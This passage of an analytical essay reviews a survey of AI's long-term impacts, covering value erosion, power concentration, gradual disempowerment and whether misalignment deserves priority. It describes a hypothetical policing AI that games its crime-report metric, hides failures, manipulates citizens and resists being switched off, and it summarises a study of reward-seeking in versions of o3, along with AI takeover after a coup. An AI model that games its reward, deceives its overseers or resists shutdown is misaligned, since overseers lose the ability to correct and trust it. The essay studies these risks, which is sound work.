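A coup could also fail to give its leader control. A comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had different goals, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

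### Moral progress and value erosion

Greater control over the future is good only if people use it well. Clarke and Whittlestone hope AI could help by playing a "Socratic" role in moral reasoning. It would look for relevant evidence, clarify people's concepts, check their logic and point out their biases, rather than tell them what is right. Elicit already had a "bias buster" that tried to point out biases. A Socratic AI would need to be neutral, however, because it can steer people towards its own answers by choosing the questions.

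Competition could make the future worse even if AI systems do exactly what people want. Today, people sacrifice time with their families to get ahead at work, but only up to a point, because someone too hungry or miserable can't keep competing. Digital people might not have that limit, since they could edit their own preferences to become more productive. Those who gave up love and play might outcompete those who didn't. Each edit could make sense for the person who made it while leaving everyone with less of what makes life worth living. Clarke and Whittlestone call this value erosion, an idea they trace to Nick Bostrom and others.

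Someone who edits themselves to love their work might be perfectly happy, so it's unclear how bad such edits would be. A strong enough agreement could forbid the worst ones, but enforcing it everywhere might require the kind of power that makes lock-in possible.

### The alignment problem

The main concern about values in the survey is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend. Developers train a system by adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well on some measure. A high score doesn't prove that the system has learned the intended goal, because other goals can produce the same score.

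Clarke and Whittlestone illustrate this with AI that runs law enforcement and learns to minimise reported crime. To use invented numbers, suppose victims report 60% of 1,000 crimes.

| What the system does | Crimes | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing new | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Prevents 100 crimes | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Makes reporting harder | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

Training on reports favours making reporting harder, even though doing so prevents no crime. The system would have to prevent about 167 crimes to get the same score without making reporting harder.

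At first, such a system might really reduce crime, so people would come to rely on it and train fewer police officers. As it got more capable, it could hide its failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. It might eventually resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because switching it off would make reported crime rise again.

One obvious defence is to ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, as many countries already do. That would catch the system in the table, but it might miss one that could also influence the surveys. The catastrophic version therefore requires AI with much more skill and much wider access than the simple version does.

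Clarke and Whittlestone think humanity could either gain control over the future or lose the chance to do so. They expect the outcome to depend on the alignment problem, who develops powerful AI first, and what they use it for.

### Misaligned behaviour in 2026

In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that such failures looked like "amusing anecdotes rather than world-ending disasters", because AI had little power to make decisions. In one well-known example, developers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

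Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for something similar in a language model. They asked whether training teaches a model to do the task or to seek high scores from the grader that evaluates its answers. This is difficult to measure because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, as Apollo Research explains in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

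The researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on made-up documents so that each version believed the grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then measured how often each version did what each side wanted. Versions from later in o3's training did what the grader wanted more often.

This is close to the policing example, with the grader in place of the crime reports. It gives the survey's argument some experimental support, but the versions all came from a single training run without safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs. We can't infer from it how often a released model would behave this way.

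## The research questions it set and how it was received

Clarke and Whittlestone end their discussion of each area in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* with questions that they think deserve more research. They ask how difficult the alignment problem is and whether we should expect "warning shots", small catastrophes from misaligned AI that would scare people into working harder on the problem.

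Clarke and Whittlestone's policing example, in which the AI gets better at hiding its failures as it becomes more capable, is a reason to doubt that such warnings would come. A failure can serve as a warning only while AI is capable enough to do serious harm but not to hide it, and nobody knows how long that period would last. The experiments that planted beliefs in versions of o3 don't count as a warning shot, since they harmed nobody.

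Clarke and Whittlestone also ask whether any governance tool could prevent a catastrophe if alignment turns out to be very hard and there is no warning. This may be their most useful question, because a tool that works in that case would probably help in easier ones too. Being able to check which goals a system had learned would also help, but in 2022 interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally) lagged well behind what the systems could do.

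### Questions in the other areas

Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that researchers studying AI's impact on science first find out which fields AI could soon automate, and then ask what effects faster progress in those fields would have. This saves them from working out the consequences of automating a field where AI can't do much yet.

Clarke and Whittlestone also want more serious thought about digital people. A world of digital people could be free of disease, material poverty and violence. But a ruler who controlled the simulation could program it so that nobody could remove them from power. Whether such a world would be better than ours depends partly on facts, such as whether digital people would be conscious, and partly on what we value.

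On conflict, Clarke and Whittlestone ask which decisions armies are likely to automate, what mistakes might follow, and whether governments should ban some uses of AI. They also ask which AI systems would help rivals cooperate and how to get people to build them. Getting them built is hard because a tool that helps two rivals reach a deal benefits both, and each may prefer that the other pay for it.

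On power, they want someone to collect the available governance tools and work out which ones are effective and feasible. They mention two:

- Under a "windfall clause", AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits.
- Governments could spread the ownership of companies and land more widely, an idea that Clarke and Whittlestone take from a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

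A company rich enough for its promise under the windfall clause to matter might also be powerful enough to break it. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest studying earlier waves of automation, which had different effects on inequality, to see which institutions kept outcomes more equal.

Clarke and Whittlestone ask what could limit the damage that persuasion tools and personalised content do to how a society forms its beliefs. They also ask whether researchers could collect data that shows if an AI helps its users or merely persuades them. If patients nearly always take an AI doctor's advice, the AI might be giving excellent advice or might just be very persuasive. To tell which, you would need cases where you already know the right treatment.

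### Choosing between two questions

The four kinds of effect determine what counts as a long-term impact. For example, the survey mentions AI that prevents discrimination in who sees job advertisements. That would help people now, but it counts only if somebody can explain how fairer advertisements would change the world for many generations. Research that makes a global catastrophe less likely counts without further explanation.

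After applying the filter, Clarke and Whittlestone choose questions mainly by how neglected they are, as Prunkl and Whittlestone did. They note that few people have explored value erosion or the use of AI for cooperation, and they end by calling for more work on lasting benefits, although they are more worried about harms. If most people in the field already study harms, one more researcher might learn more by studying benefits.

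Neglect alone isn't a sufficient reason to study a topic, since people sometimes ignore one because nobody can make progress on it. Clarke and Whittlestone don't rank their questions, score them or estimate how tractable they are. To choose between, for example, developing tools against concentrated power and building a dataset that measures persuasion, a researcher would have to add their own estimates.

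| | Tools against concentrated power | Dataset on persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of lasting harm without the work | 4% | 1% |
| Share of that risk the work would remove | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that nobody else would soon do it | 50% | 80% |
| Drop in the chance of lasting harm | 2 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |

The dataset scores four times as high as the tools, although the problem it addresses is less likely. If lasting concentration of power would be five times as bad as lasting damage to a society's beliefs, the tools would score slightly higher. Nobody has good figures for any of these rows, but two people who write down their guesses can at least see where they disagree.

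Some researchers have tried to get better guesses about the risks through Delphi studies, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and see the rest of the group's views in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts this way, and one of the risks it covers is that AI centralises power and distributes benefits unfairly. One expert imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. In another comment, an expert pointed out that studies disagree about the economic effects AI has had so far. Judgements like these could help with the first row of the table, but you can know that a risk is large without knowing how much a year of research would reduce it.

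### Responses to the survey

The forum version drew two comments, one of them a short thank-you. The other came from a doctoral researcher who studied AI in criminal justice and had helped evaluate a British government standard for transparency about algorithms. The researcher especially liked the point that AI can have long-term impacts without AGI, which they called a major blind spot in AI safety, and said that a "fancy decision tree" with enough power over people can do a lot of harm very quickly.

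The reader also thought that AI safety researchers badly neglected power and inequality, because many effective altruists disliked anything that resembled social justice and most came from backgrounds that this kind of inequality wouldn't affect. The second explanation seems plausible, though the reader's only evidence for either was personal experience.

The reader's own examples show how hard it is to connect present harms to the far future. When an AI's output sends somebody to prison, the case often stays private and researchers never hear about it. That is a serious injustice, but it doesn't obviously change anything a century from now. To call it a long-term impact, you would also have to argue, perhaps, that courts will come to rely on such systems so heavily that nobody can remove them.

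Beyond this comment, clear examples of people building on the survey are hard to find. Several other papers discuss similar topics, but many people were thinking about these problems, so the similarity alone isn't evidence of influence.

### Present-day AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which came out at the same conference as the survey, argues that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without ever becoming AGI. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse we can't recover from, or a permanent dystopia. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or makes us worse at responding to one. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might not end humanity by itself but could push countries to build and use terrible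 weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite two of Whittlestone's earlier papers, but not the survey. They know that Prunkl and Whittlestone criticised the terms "near-term" and "long-term", but keep them because they think the terms are useful when defined precisely.

Clarke and Whittlestone trace chains of cause and effect. In one, social media companies use AI to keep people's attention, which promotes content that makes people angry. Angrier voters elect politicians who refuse to compromise, and the politicians then can't pass laws to guard against pandemics or other large dangers. Another chain starts with the power of technology companies. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement, but governments may find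 it harder to regulate companies that can retaliate like this.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also go further than the survey by suggesting a rough way to compare impacts. They draw a diagram with arrows from each effect of AI to the dangers it makes worse, and count the arrows. By their count, tension between states affects five of six sources of existential risk, through arms races and the possible use of nuclear or biological weapons. AI surveillance affects only one, the risk of a stable repressive regime, so they tentatively treat it as less of a concern.

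Counting the arrows in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram can easily give the wrong answer because it ignores the size of each effect. If a repressive regime could last for millions of years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, one large effect might matter more than five small ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge this limitation and call their conclusions highly uncertain. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so the diagram can't show whether AI makes us safer overall.

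### Losing influence gradually

More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two scenarios from 2025 in which many moderate harms build up together. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society until a shock makes it collapse permanently. In the scenario by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions then slowly stop serving human interests until nobody can reverse the change.

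The survey already contains a version of this idea in its story about policing, where people hand over more and more decisions until they can't take them back. Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe in more detail how the areas affect one another. For instance, a government that gets its income from taxes on AI companies has less need for a productive workforce, so it may spend less on education and give less weight to what workers want. Clarke and Whittlestone mostly discuss their five areas one at a time, which makes such connections easy to miss.

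Jedlička doubts that things would go so smoothly, because both scenarios leave out how people would react. All their feedback loops make matters worse. Disruptive technology often provokes organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI. Highly skilled workers may also be better at organising than the textile workers were.

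People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Jedlička thinks predictions about AI could instead prevent what they predict. If enough people expect and fear superhuman AI, they might stop it from arriving. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and stresses that it could come before the technology people fear.

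Reactions would also differ from place to place. The European Union's protections for workers might soften job losses, while China's government could control both the technology and what people hear about it. Within each country, people whose jobs depend on AI might defend it against those who lost their jobs to it. Some people might also defend it out of affection. In one study that Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds with home robots within days, even though the robots couldn't talk.

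This is a good criticism, and it also applies to the survey. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss lobbying and slow legislation but say very little about strikes, protests or public opinion. Their examples of competitive pressure make it seem as if people's only options are to adopt a useful technology or lose to someone who does.

But resistance has to succeed, and the textile workers' resistance didn't. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces with advanced AI to prevent a revolution. Resistance might also get harder over time. Screenwriters can win a strike because studios need scripts, but if AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios very little. So it matters whether people push back while others still need their work.

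Jedlička concedes that society could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power, so those scenarios remain possible. The critique gives us good reason to consider more possible futures, but Jedlička doesn't say under what conditions resistance would succeed, so we can't judge from it how likely any of them is.

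### Should misalignment come first?

Many people in AI safety would accept that all these dangers are real and still work on misalignment first. One of the best-known estimates supporting this view comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen report, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten. *The Precipice* (2020), the Ord book they draw on, gives a total from all sources of about one in six, so AI accounts for more than half. These are one person's rough judgements, but if they are even close, misalignment deserves a great deal of attention.

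The misalignment pathway also explains why people couldn't fix the problem later. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power isn't enough to establish a catastrophe without an explanation of how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. A misaligned AI would have a reason to resist correction, as the policing AI does when people try to switch it off. Voters can correct ordinary inequality by raising taxes on the rich or breaking up a monopoly. By this standard, several of the survey's pathways are incomplete.

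Clarke and Whittlestone argue that any one of several pathways could be enough by itself. If engineers solved alignment completely, so that AI always did what its operators wanted, this would remove one danger but make another worse, because a would-be dictator would then have an army that never disobeyed.

Smaller risks can also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment has a 10% chance of ruining the future and three other dangers have a 3% chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9%, nearly as high as for misalignment. Working only on misalignment would leave almost half of the total risk unaddressed.

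People who put misalignment first can reply that if we solve alignment, we can ask aligned AI to help with everything else, and that our other work may be wasted if we don't. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse respond to the first point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies, resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They argue that we can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, because somebody who seizes power early, for example, can decide what aligned AI works on.

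The second half of the argument is harder to answer, because a misaligned AI that took control could undo any agreement people had made. This is a strong reason for misalignment to get more work than any other single problem, but a much weaker reason for the next researcher to choose it. That choice depends on how many people already work on each problem and how much one more could achieve, and Clarke and Whittlestone didn't estimate either.
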